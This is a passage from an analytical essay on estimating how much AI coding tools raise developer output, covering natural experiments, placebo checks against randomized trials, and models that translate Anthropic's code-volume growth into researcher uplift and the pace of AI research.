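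The same ambiguity affects Demirer and colleagues' evidence on better models. Among people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch, the estimated effect fell, levelled off, and then rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025. They attribute the rise to the new model rather than to practice, because early users of autocomplete showed no such rise while their model stayed the same. This explanation is reasonable, but anything else that raised output in late 2025 would also have raised the estimate.

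They also applied past controls to two tools without AI. They estimated that subscribing to GitHub Pro in 2022 raised commits by 14%, with a standard error of 11 points, and that adopting Docker, which packages software so that it runs the same way on any computer, raised commits by 23% in 2025. Some of the 23% may be bias, but Docker may also help developers, and some of its adopters probably began using more AI that year. If all of it were bias, and the same bias applied to interactive agents, the estimated factor of 2.09 for the agents' effect on commits would fall to 2.09 / 1.23 = 1.70.

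The effect on releases is much less certain. Releases rose by 12% among Docker adopters, compared with 10% among adopters of autocomplete and 20% among adopters of interactive agents. Given the standard errors, chance could explain the difference between Docker and either kind of AI tool.

Past controls also have to come from a time before the AI in question. The autocomplete estimate, which is consistent with field trials, uses controls from 2021, when hardly anyone had an AI coding tool. The controls for agents come from 2024, when many developers already used autocomplete and chatbots, so those estimates leave out part of AI's total effect. For a model released in late 2026, controls from a year earlier would often be using agents. Going back to 2021 would restore a baseline without AI, but researchers would then have to assume that nothing else important had changed in five years.

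### Italy's ChatGPT ban

Some events change who can use AI for reasons unrelated to anyone's workload. On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and Italians regained access four weeks later. Developers in nearby countries kept their access. A ban like this can provide a comparison even when everybody uses AI, because it creates a group without access.

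Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, estimated that Italian developers' output fell by about 50% for two business days after Italy banned ChatGPT, then recovered. They used data on just over 8,000 GitHub users. Their 2024 paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, replaces that one. It used data on more than 36,000 users and found no significant overall change. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied the whole ban and found a 6.4% fall.

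| | Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison countries | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Period | Four working days before and four after | Eight weeks before, four during, four after |
| Outcome | Whether a user produced anything that day | Weekly commits, pull requests and new projects |
| Overall effect | +0.6 points from a base of 23%, not significant | −6.4% |
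| Less experienced users | +1.9 points from a base of 23% | −15.2% |

The studies disagree most about less experienced developers. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes had been holding them back, since novices are worse at spotting wrong answers. Bonabi and colleagues suggest that novices had come to depend on ChatGPT, and argue that a few days is too short to show the effect of losing AI because software projects move in longer cycles.

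The difference in study length can't fully explain the conflict, because Bonabi and colleagues' week-by-week estimates show output falling by 8% in the first week of the ban, which includes the four days that Kreitmeir and Raschky studied. The measure of output doesn't explain it either, since Kreitmeir and Raschky got similar results when they counted activity instead of recording only whether there was any. The studies also differ in which countries they chose, how they matched users and how they defined experience. The longer study deserves somewhat more weight because it found that output fell when the ban began and returned to its old level when the ban ended, but the effect on novices remains unsettled.

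Both studies estimate the effect of the ban on all Italian developers in their data, including people who had never used ChatGPT. Other Italians evaded the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a jump in Google searches for virtual private networks and in the use of Tor, both of which hide a user's location. GitHub Copilot also remained available. If only a quarter of developers actually lost AI help, an average fall of 6.4% across all developers would mean an average fall of about 26% among those who lost it.

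This dilution may help explain why natural experiments usually find smaller gains than trials, because natural experiments often change access for many people whose AI use stays the same. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues instead take the difference as a sign that firms struggle to fit AI into real work.

### Languages, cut-offs and defaults

The first version of Copilot officially supported only some programming languages. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference in support to study open-source projects owned by Microsoft. It compares projects written mainly in supported languages with projects in other languages, before and after Copilot's preview began in June 2021.

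Projects in supported languages had more code, commits and pull requests, and their pull requests needed 2.4% more rework. The least active contributors made 43.5% more commits. Core contributors, who maintain the projects, made 19% fewer commits and reviewed 6.5% more code.

The 19% fall is the effect of working on a project where anyone could use Copilot, rather than of using it, so it includes the time that core contributors spent reviewing other people's AI-assisted code. Because of this spillover, comparing Copilot users with non-users inside one of these projects would overstate Copilot's effect.

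Comparing languages assumes that projects in those languages would have grown at similar rates without Copilot. If one supported language suddenly became popular for other reasons, its growth would look like an effect of AI. The comparison is also hard to repeat now, because current models can write code in almost any widely used language.

An eligibility threshold gives a narrower comparison. GitHub offered free Copilot to open-source maintainers who passed a threshold, and maintainers just above it should closely resemble those just below it. As with Raymond and Dillon's contract review dates, the analyst divides the difference in output between the two groups by the difference in their Copilot use. This design, a fuzzy regression discontinuity, gives the effect only for maintainers near the threshold who used Copilot because it was free. It fails if maintainers can push themselves over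 the threshold or if passing it brings other benefits.

The published work on this threshold examined how maintainers divided their time, not how much they produced in total. It found the same shift from coordination to coding that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe. A lab could create its own threshold when it lacks the computing power to give everyone a new model. It would need to rank people by a rule fixed in advance, such as the date of their request, and keep records for those just below the threshold.

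Software companies can also change many people's behaviour by changing a default setting. The economist Suproteem Sarkar studied what happened when the code editor Cursor made its agent the default, and Demirer and colleagues cite his result among gains of 35–40%. Firms that already used Cursor did not choose the date of this change, so a busy project is less likely to explain a rise in their output. The estimate compares the agent with Cursor's earlier AI features, not with working without AI. It also captures little of the agent's effect on the keenest users, who would have switched it on before it became the default. If the company changes the default and releases a better model at the same time, the two effects are hard to separate.

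### Outages and withdrawn models

An outage at one AI provider removes AI without warning, so an analyst can compare its users' output during those hours with the output of people who rely on a different provider. The main difficulty is that people postpone work until the service returns. Suppose a team normally merges 12 changes every three hours. During a three-hour outage it merges 6, and in the next three hours it merges 18. An analyst who counted only the outage hours would estimate that AI doubles output, while one who counted all six hours would estimate no effect, and neither estimate measures the effect of having AI for a year.

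Outages also cause less disruption as developers gain access to several providers. If people switch to another model within minutes, the comparison measures the disruption from switching and the difference between the two models. Hua's study of the withdrawal of Fable 5 had the same limitation, because most users switched to an older model. Researchers could use an outage to measure AI's whole effect only if it cut off every adequate substitute.

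### Why losing AI need not reverse the gain from having it

Suppose Ana merged 20 changes a month before she had AI and merges 26 with it. If her work is otherwise unchanged, her uplift is 26/20 = 1.3. After a year, an outage forces her to work by hand. She is out of practice, and AI wrote much of the code she has to edit, which she doesn't know well, so she merges only 17 changes a month. An analyst who used the outage as the baseline would calculate an uplift of 26/17 = 1.53.

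The error can also go the other way. If Ana spent the year using AI to build good tests and automate her releases, she might still merge 23 changes without AI. The uplift estimated from the outage would then be 26/23 = 1.13, because she would still have the benefits of her earlier AI use.

These calculations have different counterfactuals. The outage estimate compares Ana with a version of herself who has just lost AI, while the original 1.3 compares her with a version who never had it. The outage estimate is the one a company needs when judging whether it could cope with an outage. If a lab wants to know how much AI has accelerated its work, it needs the comparison with never having had AI. An outage gives the right answer to that question only if a year of AI use has left Ana's skills, tools and projects much as they would have been without it.

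The Italian ban provides a little evidence on this. If losing ChatGPT had only removed its immediate help, output should have recovered as soon as access returned. Bonabi and colleagues write that novices had not fully recovered after four weeks, which would suggest a more lasting disruption. But they also report no significant difference between output before and after the ban in any experience group, so the shortfall could be noise.

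Experienced users' output did not fall significantly during Italy's ChatGPT ban, but this is weak evidence of how much developers depend on AI today. ChatGPT had been public for only four months when the ban began, and developers used it mostly for answers and snippets of code. People who have spent a year or more delegating whole tasks to agents have changed their work far more. A ban today would probably cause a larger initial fall in output, and a smaller share of that fall would be output that AI had added.

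## Checking observational estimates

Estimates for coding agents so far range from almost no effect to a doubling of commits, and many have narrow confidence intervals. Those intervals cover only random variation, so they would be just as narrow if every adopter had started a busy project on the day of adoption. An analyst can check how large the remaining error might be by running the same method where the true effect must be zero, or where a randomized trial has already measured it.

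### Pretend adoption dates

A placebo date is a pretend adoption date from before anyone had the tool. The analyst deletes all data from the real adoption onwards and runs the full analysis as if adoption had happened on the placebo date. The estimated effect should be close to zero. If it is far from zero, either adopters were already diverging from the comparison group or the model projects trends badly.

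Murphy-Hill and colleagues ran this check at Microsoft with a pretend launch and found no significant effect, but the interval around the result implies a standard error of about 4.9 points, so the test was not sensitive. A true bias of 5 points would have given a significant placebo result only about one time in six, and a bias of 10 points about half the time. Trying many pretend dates is better than trying one because the spread of the results shows how far off the method typically is.

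Even if many placebo adoption dates show no effect, a busy project that began at the real adoption date could still bias the estimate. Engineers chose when to adopt AI, and their reasons for choosing that date don't apply to the placebo dates.

### Tools without AI

A placebo tool provides a closer test, because people choose when to adopt it, as they do with AI tools. Demirer and colleagues ran their design on two such tools, the GitHub Pro subscription and Docker. These were careful choices because they dated GitHub Pro adoption by subscription, as they did for autocomplete, and Docker adoption by the first appearance of a configuration file, as they did for Claude Code.

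In the first week after adoption, commits were 137% above the earlier average for GitHub Pro and 413% above it for Docker, relative to the controls. Both spikes faded within about five weeks. People evidently adopt tools during bursts of activity, so a researcher who stopped measuring after a month could mistake the burst for an effect of the tool. The estimates below are for weeks 21 to 30, with standard errors in brackets.

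| Output | GitHub Pro | Docker | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +179% (81) | +183% (31) | +228% (18) | +741% (19) |
| Files changed | +26% (16) | +68% (6) | +51% (5) | +187% (4) |
| Commits | +14% (11) | +23% (4) | +36% (3) | +109% (3) |
| Pull requests | −23% (15) | +22% (4) | +11% (3) | +65% (2) |

The estimates for agents are far above Docker's in every row, so a general tendency to adopt tools in busy periods cannot explain most of agents' estimated effect. But Docker's estimates are higher than autocomplete's for files and pull requests, so unless Docker itself makes developers more productive, this design can produce estimates as large as autocomplete's with no AI involved. GitHub Pro is a closer match for autocomplete, but the study had only about 1,200 subscribers. The interval for their commits runs from −7% to +36%, so the bias could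 be zero or as large as the whole autocomplete estimate.

A placebo tool also can't reveal bias that is specific to AI. For example, someone who installs an agent may have saved up small tasks for it, which few people do before installing Docker.

In a second analysis, Murphy-Hill and colleagues compared different weeks for the same engineer. They found that engineers merged 50% more pull requests in weeks when they used a terminal agent on at least five days than in weeks when they didn't use one, and 15% more in weeks when they used one on three days. But an engineer who works only two days in a week can't use an agent on five days. Repeating the regression with the number of days on which the engineer opened an email program would show how much of the rise comes from being at work.

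### Outcomes that AI should not affect

The third check keeps the real tool and adoption date but measures an outcome the tool can't have affected. Suppose a team's merged changes rise by 30% when it adopts an agent, and in the same month customers file 20% more bug reports about versions released a year earlier. The agent can't have caused those reports, so the team's workload must have grown for another reason. If merged changes usually rise by 1% for every 2% rise in bug reports, the extra workload accounts for a 10% rise in output, and the estimated uplift falls from 1.3 to 1.3/1.1 = 1.18.

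If the bug reports had stayed level, the analyst could rule out a surge of bugs, but not a new project, which brings in feature requests without changing the number of bug reports. The check works best when whatever might have biased the main estimate would affect both outcomes by similar amounts, while AI would affect only the main one. Outcomes that AI doesn't affect are getting harder to find as people use it for email, planning and support as well as for code.

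### What comparisons with trials have found elsewhere

An estimate can pass all three checks and still be wrong. A stronger test is to estimate an effect that a randomized trial has also measured, then compare the results. The economist Robert LaLonde did this in 1986 with the National Supported Work programme, a US job-training scheme that had assigned places at random. He replaced the trial's control group with people from national surveys and found that the standard methods of the time often failed to reproduce the trial's result.

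Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, review four decades of research and conclude that nonexperimental methods can sometimes reproduce a trial's result, and that researchers now have better tools for judging when. Young and Dillon (2026), in *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, reran a version of LaLonde's data with current methods. The trial estimate of the gain in earnings was about $1,770. With comparison workers from one survey, four methods gave estimates between roughly $1,100 and $2,400, so the errors reached almost 40%. With workers from another survey, three methods gave about $1,000, and the fourth, which matched people by their estimated probability of entering the programme, gave about −$1,300. Both comparisons were hard because few people in either survey resembled the trainees.

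Larger and richer datasets don't necessarily solve this. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, tried to recover the results of 663 large advertising experiments at Facebook from the platform's detailed user logs. Neither of their two methods, one of which was based on machine learning, could do it reliably. Facebook's systems use complex, changing rules to decide who sees an advertisement, and the analyst has to correct for that selection.

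*Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2021) reports four comparisons at Twitter in which users could choose whether to use a feature, as they often can with AI tools. In each trial, Twitter turned a feature on by default for one random group and withheld it from another. Between 1% and 10% of the group with the feature turned it off. The observational analysis ignored the control group and compared people who kept the feature with people who rejected it, adjusting for up to twelve characteristics such as account age and number of followers.

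In the trials, personalised push notifications, emails and timelines increased the time people spent on Twitter, but every observational method estimated a decrease. For a filter that hid low-quality notifications, the observational estimates had the right sign but were 2.5 to 5 times too large. The usual test of balance did not reveal these errors, because after weighting the two groups were similar on almost every recorded characteristic.

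Twitter was a harder test than most studies of coding tools face, because people who kept the default setting had no adoption date, so the researchers couldn't compare anyone's behaviour before and after adoption. Methods that use each group's own past have done better. *A reanalysis of cluster randomized trials showed interrupted time-series studies were valuable in health system evaluation* (Fretheim and colleagues, 2015) dropped the control groups from several health-care trials and analysed the remaining data as interrupted time series. Most of the results agreed with the trials to within their confidence intervals, although the comparison also showed the value of having a control group.

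St. Clair, Cook and Hallberg (2014) ran a similar test in education. They kept the treated schools from a randomized trial, replaced its control schools with schools that had not taken part, and used six rounds of test scores from before the programme. The estimates were very close to the trial's. Using more rounds of earlier scores helped when the difference in trends between the two groups was modelled correctly, but could increase the bias when it wasn't.

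These results are encouraging for a company that gives everyone an agent on a date set by management. They are much less relevant to developers who choose when to adopt, because the trial fixed the treatment date in both studies. The date was also fixed in the advertising campaign for which Brodersen and colleagues found a close match.

### One Windows feature, released two ways

Young and Dillon also had new data on people who chose for themselves whether to use a feature. In December 2022, Microsoft turned on a new Windows feature for a random subset of devices. Other users could turn it on in their settings, and 4.5% of a comparable sample had done so. The researchers could therefore estimate the feature's effect from these volunteers and check that estimate against the randomized trial. Their methods for doing this all assume unconfoundedness, which means that once the analyst adjusts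 for the recorded characteristics, nothing else affects both adoption and the outcome.

The adjusted estimates matched the trial for a general measure of device performance. For the outcome the feature was meant to change, the best methods gave an estimated fall of 54%, compared with 43% in the trial, and were hardly more accurate than a raw comparison of users with non-users. The devices, weeks, volunteers and methods were the same for both outcomes. A log analysis that agrees with a trial on commits could therefore still be wrong about releases.

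The most likely explanation is a missing confounder. Microsoft's standard list of user and device characteristics explained about 13% of the variation in general performance, which was enough, but among adopters the same list predicted the targeted outcome barely better than guessing. An analyst of development logs can do this check without a trial by measuring how well the recorded characteristics predict output.

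The standard sensitivity check made the inaccurate estimate look more robust than the accurate one. It calculates how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to bring an estimate down to zero. The confounder would have to explain about 75% of the remaining variation in both adoption and the outcome for the inaccurate estimate, but only 1.3% for the accurate one. The inaccurate estimate was for the targeted outcome, where the effect was so large that the estimate stayed far from zero despite serious bias. The accurate estimate was for general performance, where the effect was tiny. Readers can misinterpret bounds on parallel trends in the same way if they look only at the point where the effect disappears. For example, the possible bias may be too small to reduce an estimated uplift of 1.5 to 1, which would mean no effect, but large enough that the true uplift is only 1.3.

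Where the methods worked, they depended on careful preparation. Young and Dillon dropped the 32% of devices whose estimated chance of adoption was too extreme for a fair comparison, most of which almost never adopt. They also chose their prediction models by testing them on data that had not been used to fit them. With badly tuned models, the adjusted estimate was no better than the raw comparison. The methods correctly ranked groups of devices by how strongly the feature affected them, even though the estimate for every group was too large. Logs may likewise be a better guide to which developers gain most from AI than to how much they gain.

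### Three trials of Copilot

For AI coding tools, the main benchmark is the three company trials that Cui and colleagues analysed. They ran in 2022 and 2023 and tested GitHub Copilot, which then only completed code as developers typed. At Microsoft and Accenture, randomly chosen developers could use Copilot while the others waited. The third trial was a staggered rollout at an electronics manufacturer.

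Many developers who got access didn't use it. At Microsoft, take-up reached 42.5% only after two reminder emails in February 2023. Cui and colleagues therefore divide the difference in output between the groups by the difference in take-up, as Raymond and Dillon did with contract review dates, and give more weight to weeks in which take-up differed most. They also run a two-way fixed-effects regression on the same companies' logs, using developers' own adoption dates and ignoring the random assignment. The table shows the change in completed pull requests, with standard errors in brackets.

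| Company | Developers analysed | Trial estimate | Estimate from adoption dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,521 | +27.4% (12.9) | +7.6% (2.5) |
| Accenture | 316 | +17.9% (18.7) | +52.7% (9.5) |
| Electronics manufacturer | 3,030 | +54.0% (42.6) | +1.7% (2.5) |
| Combined | 4,867 | +26.1% (10.3) | +6.2% (1.7) |

The combined trial figure weights each company's estimate by its precision, so Microsoft's estimate gets 64% of the weight. Including Accenture's other trial, which was abandoned, would lower the combined figure to 21%.

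An analyst with only the logs would have reported a gain of 6%, with an interval from 3% to 10%, and would have had no reason to suspect that the trials' estimate was 26%. The gap is about 1.9 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. But the adoption-date estimate is lower than the trial estimate at two companies and much higher at Accenture, so no single correction would make the two sets of estimates match.

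Some of the shortfall may come from the two-way regression, which underestimates effects that grow over time. When Cui and colleagues split the adoption-date estimate by time since adoption, it was 2% for the first three months and 11% later. The two columns also cover somewhat different groups, because the trial estimate applies to developers who adopted because they were offered access, and the other applies to everyone who adopted.

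### How much disagreement the trials would hide

Demirer and colleagues estimated the effect of the same tool in 2022 from public GitHub records, and describe their result as consistent with the trials. This is fair for pull requests, where they estimated a rise of 11.0% (standard error 2.7 points) and the trials found 26.1%. The gap of 15 points is 1.4 standard errors. The agreement is worse for commits, where they estimated a rise of 35.9% (standard error 2.9 points) and the trials found 13.6% (standard error 10.0 points). That gap is 2.1 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one at least as large about one time in thirty. If the trials are right, the log estimates are too low for pull requests and too high for commits.

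The estimated effects on commits are closer when the developers compared are similar. Demirer and colleagues' average weights all developers equally, but in the more active half of their sample, autocomplete raised commits by only 21%. Microsoft's developers made about nine commits a week before the trial, which would put most of their activity in that half. The trial there found an 18% rise. Comparing it with the more active half is reasonable, but anyone who looks for a matching subgroup after seeing the trial's result has a good chance of finding one.

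Even the agreement on pull requests is weak evidence, because the trials are so imprecise. The gap between the two estimates has a standard error of

√(10.3² + 2.7²) = 10.6 points

so it would have to exceed about 21 points to be significant at the 5% level. Any log estimate between 5% and 47% would have counted as consistent. Suppose the true effect is 26%, and a useless method finds zero every time, apart from noise of 2.7 points. It would still agree with a trial of this precision about one time in three.

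The comparison also covers only autocomplete. The estimates for agents come from different adopters in a different year, and METR's second trial, which did allow agents, is too unreliable to use as a benchmark. Agents passed the Docker check by a wide margin, so they probably have some effect on commits, but it is still unknown how far the 109% estimate might be from the true effect.

### A blind validation study

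A better test would be to run the log analysis on teams that are also in a trial. Suppose a company holds a lottery that gives half of its teams access to a new agent. The trial analysts compare the two halves. The log analysts receive records only for the half with access, where developers can adopt the agent whenever they like or not at all. They estimate the agent's effect from those choices. Each group submits its estimate before seeing the other's.

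Blinding is important because different reasonable estimators put Cursor's effect on commits anywhere from −1% to +18%, so an analyst who knew the trial's result could easily settle on the method that matched it. The log analysts should also file the results of their placebo checks. If estimates that passed were no closer to the trial's result than estimates that failed, other researchers would know to trust those checks less.

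Both groups must estimate the same quantity, or a disagreement between their estimates will be impossible to interpret. The natural choice is the agent's effect on the developers who adopt it, using the same weeks and the same measure of output. The company could also copy the Windows release by leaving a third set of teams, chosen at random, out of the lottery and letting them adopt freely. The log analysts could then use non-adopters from a wider group of teams.

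The main obstacle is sample size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a bias of 10 points, the gap between the two estimates needs a standard error of about 3.6 points. Even if the log estimate had no error, that would take about eight times as many developers as the Copilot trials had. Doubling the difference in take-up between the two halves would cut this to about twice as many as the trials had. Getting one half to use the agent promptly and keeping the other half waiting longer may therefore be easier than recruiting more teams.

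If the waiting teams keep their current model so that nobody has to work without AI, the study will test only how well log-based estimates match the effect of a model upgrade.

An AI lab that releases several models a year could repeat the exercise with each one and record how far the log estimate missed. If the misses averaged zero with a standard deviation of 12 points, a later log estimate of 30% should have an interval of about 24 points on either side, no matter how small its own standard error was.

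## From developer output to the speed of AI research

Even a log estimate that matched the result of a perfect trial would measure only AI's effect on what developers produce. Researchers also plan, discuss and interpret results, so writing twice as much code doesn't make their research go twice as fast. Their experiments also need computing power, which faster coding doesn't provide.

Estimating AI's effect on the speed of research from its effect on code therefore requires two more quantities. Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI raises a researcher's total effective output, with compute held fixed. AI research acceleration is the factor by which AI raises the pace of a lab's AI progress, which depends on compute as well as labour.

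### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the company's engineers merged eight times as many lines of code per person per day as in 2024. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model, as without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

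In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out what eight times as much code would imply for researcher uplift. He defines an uplift of 3 to mean that AI is as useful as having every researcher do everything three times as fast. Having three times as many researchers would be less useful, because many research steps must be done in sequence.

His simplest model is the Cobb-Douglas production function, which economists use for goods that need more than one input:

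research output = C^b × N^(1 − b)

C is the amount of code, N is the amount of everything else researchers produce, and b is the share of their time that coding took before AI. If AI multiplies code by M and leaves the rest unchanged, researcher uplift is

U = M^b

With eight times as much code (M = 8) and b = 0.5, research output grows by a factor of U = √8 ≈ 2.83. Eight times as much code is three doublings, and each doubling multiplies research output by about 1.41.

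Kwa chose 0.5 because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and he kept it fixed throughout. U depends heavily on this value. It is exactly 2 if researchers spent a third of their time coding before AI, and 3.5 if they spent 60%. A lab could replace this guess with an estimate from 2024 calendars or activity logs.

The estimate is too low because it assumes that AI does nothing for the rest of the job. If AI raised output on that part by a factor of 1.3, U would be 3.22.

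### When code can or cannot replace other work

Cobb-Douglas fixes how easily extra code can make up for a lack of other work. Kwa also tried the more general function that Demirer and colleagues used for bottlenecks, in which the elasticity of substitution, σ, can vary. Code and other work are complements when σ is low and substitutes when it is high, as when a researcher runs twenty easy experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run.

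Let g be the factor by which AI speeds up an hour of coding. If researchers divide their time so as to get the most research done,

U = (b × g^(σ − 1) + 1 − b)^(1/(σ − 1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ − 1)

The analyst gets M from the logs and chooses b and σ, and the two equations then determine g and U. With b = 0.5 and σ = 2, for example, U is (g + 1)/2 and M is 2g²/(g + 1). Setting M to 8 gives g = 4.83 and U = 2.91. Code output rises by more than 4.83 times because researchers also increase the share of their time spent on code from 50% to 83%.

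The table gives Kwa's results for M = 8. The last column repeats the calculation for M = 45.

| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding, M = 8 | Time now spent coding, M = 8 | Uplift, M = 8 | Uplift, M = 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 | 3.7 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 | 12.2 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 | 16.0 |

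With M = 8, the uplift barely changes with how well code substitutes for other work, because two effects offset each other. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will cut back on coding, so an eightfold rise in code means that AI has made coding enormously faster and freed most of the time they spent on it for other work. If code is a good substitute, researchers will spend more hours coding, so a much smaller speed-up per hour produces the same rise.

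How closely the two effects offset each other depends on M. For σ close to 1,

change in ln U ≈ b(1 − b) × ((ln M)²/2 − ln M) × (σ − 1)

The middle term is zero when M = e² ≈ 7.39. At M = 8 it is 0.08, so changing σ by one unit changes the uplift by about 2%. Kwa calls this a mathematical coincidence, and it probably no longer holds. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) quotes a securities filing in which Anthropic put daily code per engineer in the third quarter of 2026 at more than 45 times the 2024 average. If the filing counts code the same way as the earlier figure, the middle term is now 3.4, and the same model gives an uplift anywhere from 3.7 to 12.2 for σ between 0.5 and 2.

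Kwa also uses M = 8 to argue that σ is at least 0.5. If σ were zero, researchers would need code and other work in fixed proportions. With half of all time spent coding, neither uplift nor the multiple of useful code could exceed 2, however fast coding became. If σ were 0.3, reaching M = 8 would require coding to be 114 times as fast and to take up only 3.5% of researchers' time, which Kwa finds implausible.

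This argument assumes that researchers write only code that is worth their time. Someone who is confident that code can't replace thinking could instead conclude that much of the eightfold increase is waste. Records of how researchers spend their time would help. If they still spend about half of it on code, either σ is close to 1 or they are coding more than they should.

### When AI speeds up routine code most

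AI probably speeds up writing a quick plotting script more than it speeds up writing the code for a large training run. Kwa's third model therefore divides code into low-stakes and high-stakes work, and assumes the speed-up on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speed-up on low-stakes code. It treats the two kinds of code as complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and still uses a Cobb-Douglas function to combine code with everything else.

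Suppose researchers used to split their coding time equally between low-stakes and high-stakes code. An eightfold rise in total lines then requires a speed-up of 22.6 for low-stakes code and 2.8 for high-stakes code. Researchers shift time towards the slower, high-stakes work, which rises from 50% to 74% of their coding time. They end up with 11.8 times as much low-stakes code and 4.2 times as much high-stakes code, an average of 8. But high-stakes code is now scarce relative to low-stakes code, so the combination is worth only 6.2 times as much as before (the harmonic mean of 11.8 and 4.2). Researcher uplift is √6.2 = 2.49.

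| Low-stakes share of coding time before AI | Low-stakes speed-up | High-stakes speed-up | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.4 | 2.1 | 2.33 |
| 70% | 13.8 | 2.4 | 2.39 |
| 50% | 22.6 | 2.8 | 2.49 |
| 30% | 44.9 | 3.6 | 2.66 |

Kwa rejects shares outside this range because a lower share would require a speed-up above 45, and a higher one would mean that researchers at a frontier lab had spent almost all their coding time on trivial work. The results are less stable than in the simpler model. Varying the elasticity between the two kinds of code from 0.5 to 2 changes the uplift by up to 11% in the first row and 17% in the last.

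### What lowers the estimate

All three models treat a line of code written in 2026 as equivalent to one written in 2024. The most measurable problem with this is verbosity, meaning extra lines that do the same job. Kwa examined the ten developers in METR's first trial who had completed tasks both with and without AI. Their AI-assisted tasks added about 1.83 times as many lines as their other tasks, with an interval from 1.22 to 2.57. Dividing the 8-fold increase in code by 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold increase. With that figure, the Cobb-Douglas uplift falls to 2.09, and the model with two kinds of code gives 1.84 to 2.08.

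Kwa doubts that verbosity explains much more than this. Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the baseline at the end of 2025, when AI already wrote most of it, and rose to 5.8 times and then 8 times over the next two quarters. The newer models do not seem to him much wordier than the older ones, so most of the later rise must have another cause. But people may stop reading and trimming code when AI writes so much of it. A lab could check whether its code has become wordier by having a model remove every unnecessary line from samples of old and new code, without changing what the code does, and comparing how much each sample shrinks.

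It is harder to correct for "Cadillac tasks", METR's term for low-value work that people take on only because AI has made it quick. Kwa's models already include diminishing returns to extra code, so an analyst should discount only for waste beyond that.

Researchers may also spend too much time coding because AI has made it more fun. In the Cobb-Douglas model, the best share of time for coding stays at 50%. If they spend 70% instead, their other output falls to 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 of its old level, and the uplift is √(8 × 0.6) = 2.19, even if every line of code is useful.

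Nate Rush, a co-author of METR's first trial, objected to a draft of Kwa's analysis, and Kwa published the objection with it. Rush considers a twofold uplift plausible but thinks Kwa relies too much on one metric. He argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times. The table shows how these corrections change the Cobb-Douglas estimate.

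| Correction | Increase in useful code | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2.83 |
| Verbosity of 1.22 | 6.6 | 2.56 |
| Verbosity of 1.83 | 4.4 | 2.09 |
| Verbosity of 2.57 | 3.1 | 1.76 |
| Rush's figures | about 2.5 | 1.58 |
| Verbosity of 1.83, and half of the rest worthless | 2.2 | 1.48 |

Rush also questioned which population the figure describes. The eightfold rise is in total code divided by the number of contributors, and the formula gives a lower answer if a few people account for most of the rise. In an extreme case, 10 engineers out of 100 would write 71 times as much code as before and the other 90 the same amount. Average output would still rise eightfold, but applying the formula to each engineer and averaging the results gives an uplift of only 1.74. Merged code also includes work on Anthropic's products, and Kwa accepts that research would have sped up by less if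 the gains were mostly outside research.

Kwa concludes that coding agents alone probably give Anthropic's researchers an uplift above 2, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. This seems too confident for the second quarter of 2026. Adjusting for verbosity at its central value removes nearly all the margin above 2, and Kwa considers some low-value code and some misuse of time plausible. His best reply is that AI also helps with work other than coding, which the models leave out, but the lines of code don't measure how much it helps there.

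### Adding compute

Training experiments can take hours or weeks on a cluster that many researchers share. If researchers think and code 2.83 times as fast but the cluster stays the same size, they will spend more of their time waiting for results or will have to settle for smaller experiments. Kwa allows for this with the formula

speed of research = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

where labour and compute are both multiples of their old levels. With compute held fixed, an uplift of 2.83 speeds up research by 2.83^0.55 = 1.77. To double the speed of research, uplift would have to reach 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5.

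The exponent comes from Ryan Greenblatt, who set it out in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post for an AI safety organisation. It is his judgement, not a statistical estimate, and he finds exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 for labour "somewhat plausible" too. The formula also covers only research that improves algorithms. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one third to larger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect. On his figures,

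speed of AI progress = 2/3 × (speed of research on algorithms) + 1/3

so an uplift of 2.83 raises the overall pace of AI progress by a factor of 1.51. Doubling that pace takes an uplift of 5.3, well above Kwa's 3.5.

| Labour exponent | Algorithm research, at an uplift of 2.83 | All AI progress, at an uplift of 2.83 | Uplift needed to double algorithm research | Uplift needed to double all AI progress |
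|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.37 | 1.24 | 10 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 1.77 | 1.51 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.07 | 1.71 | 2.7 | 3.7 |

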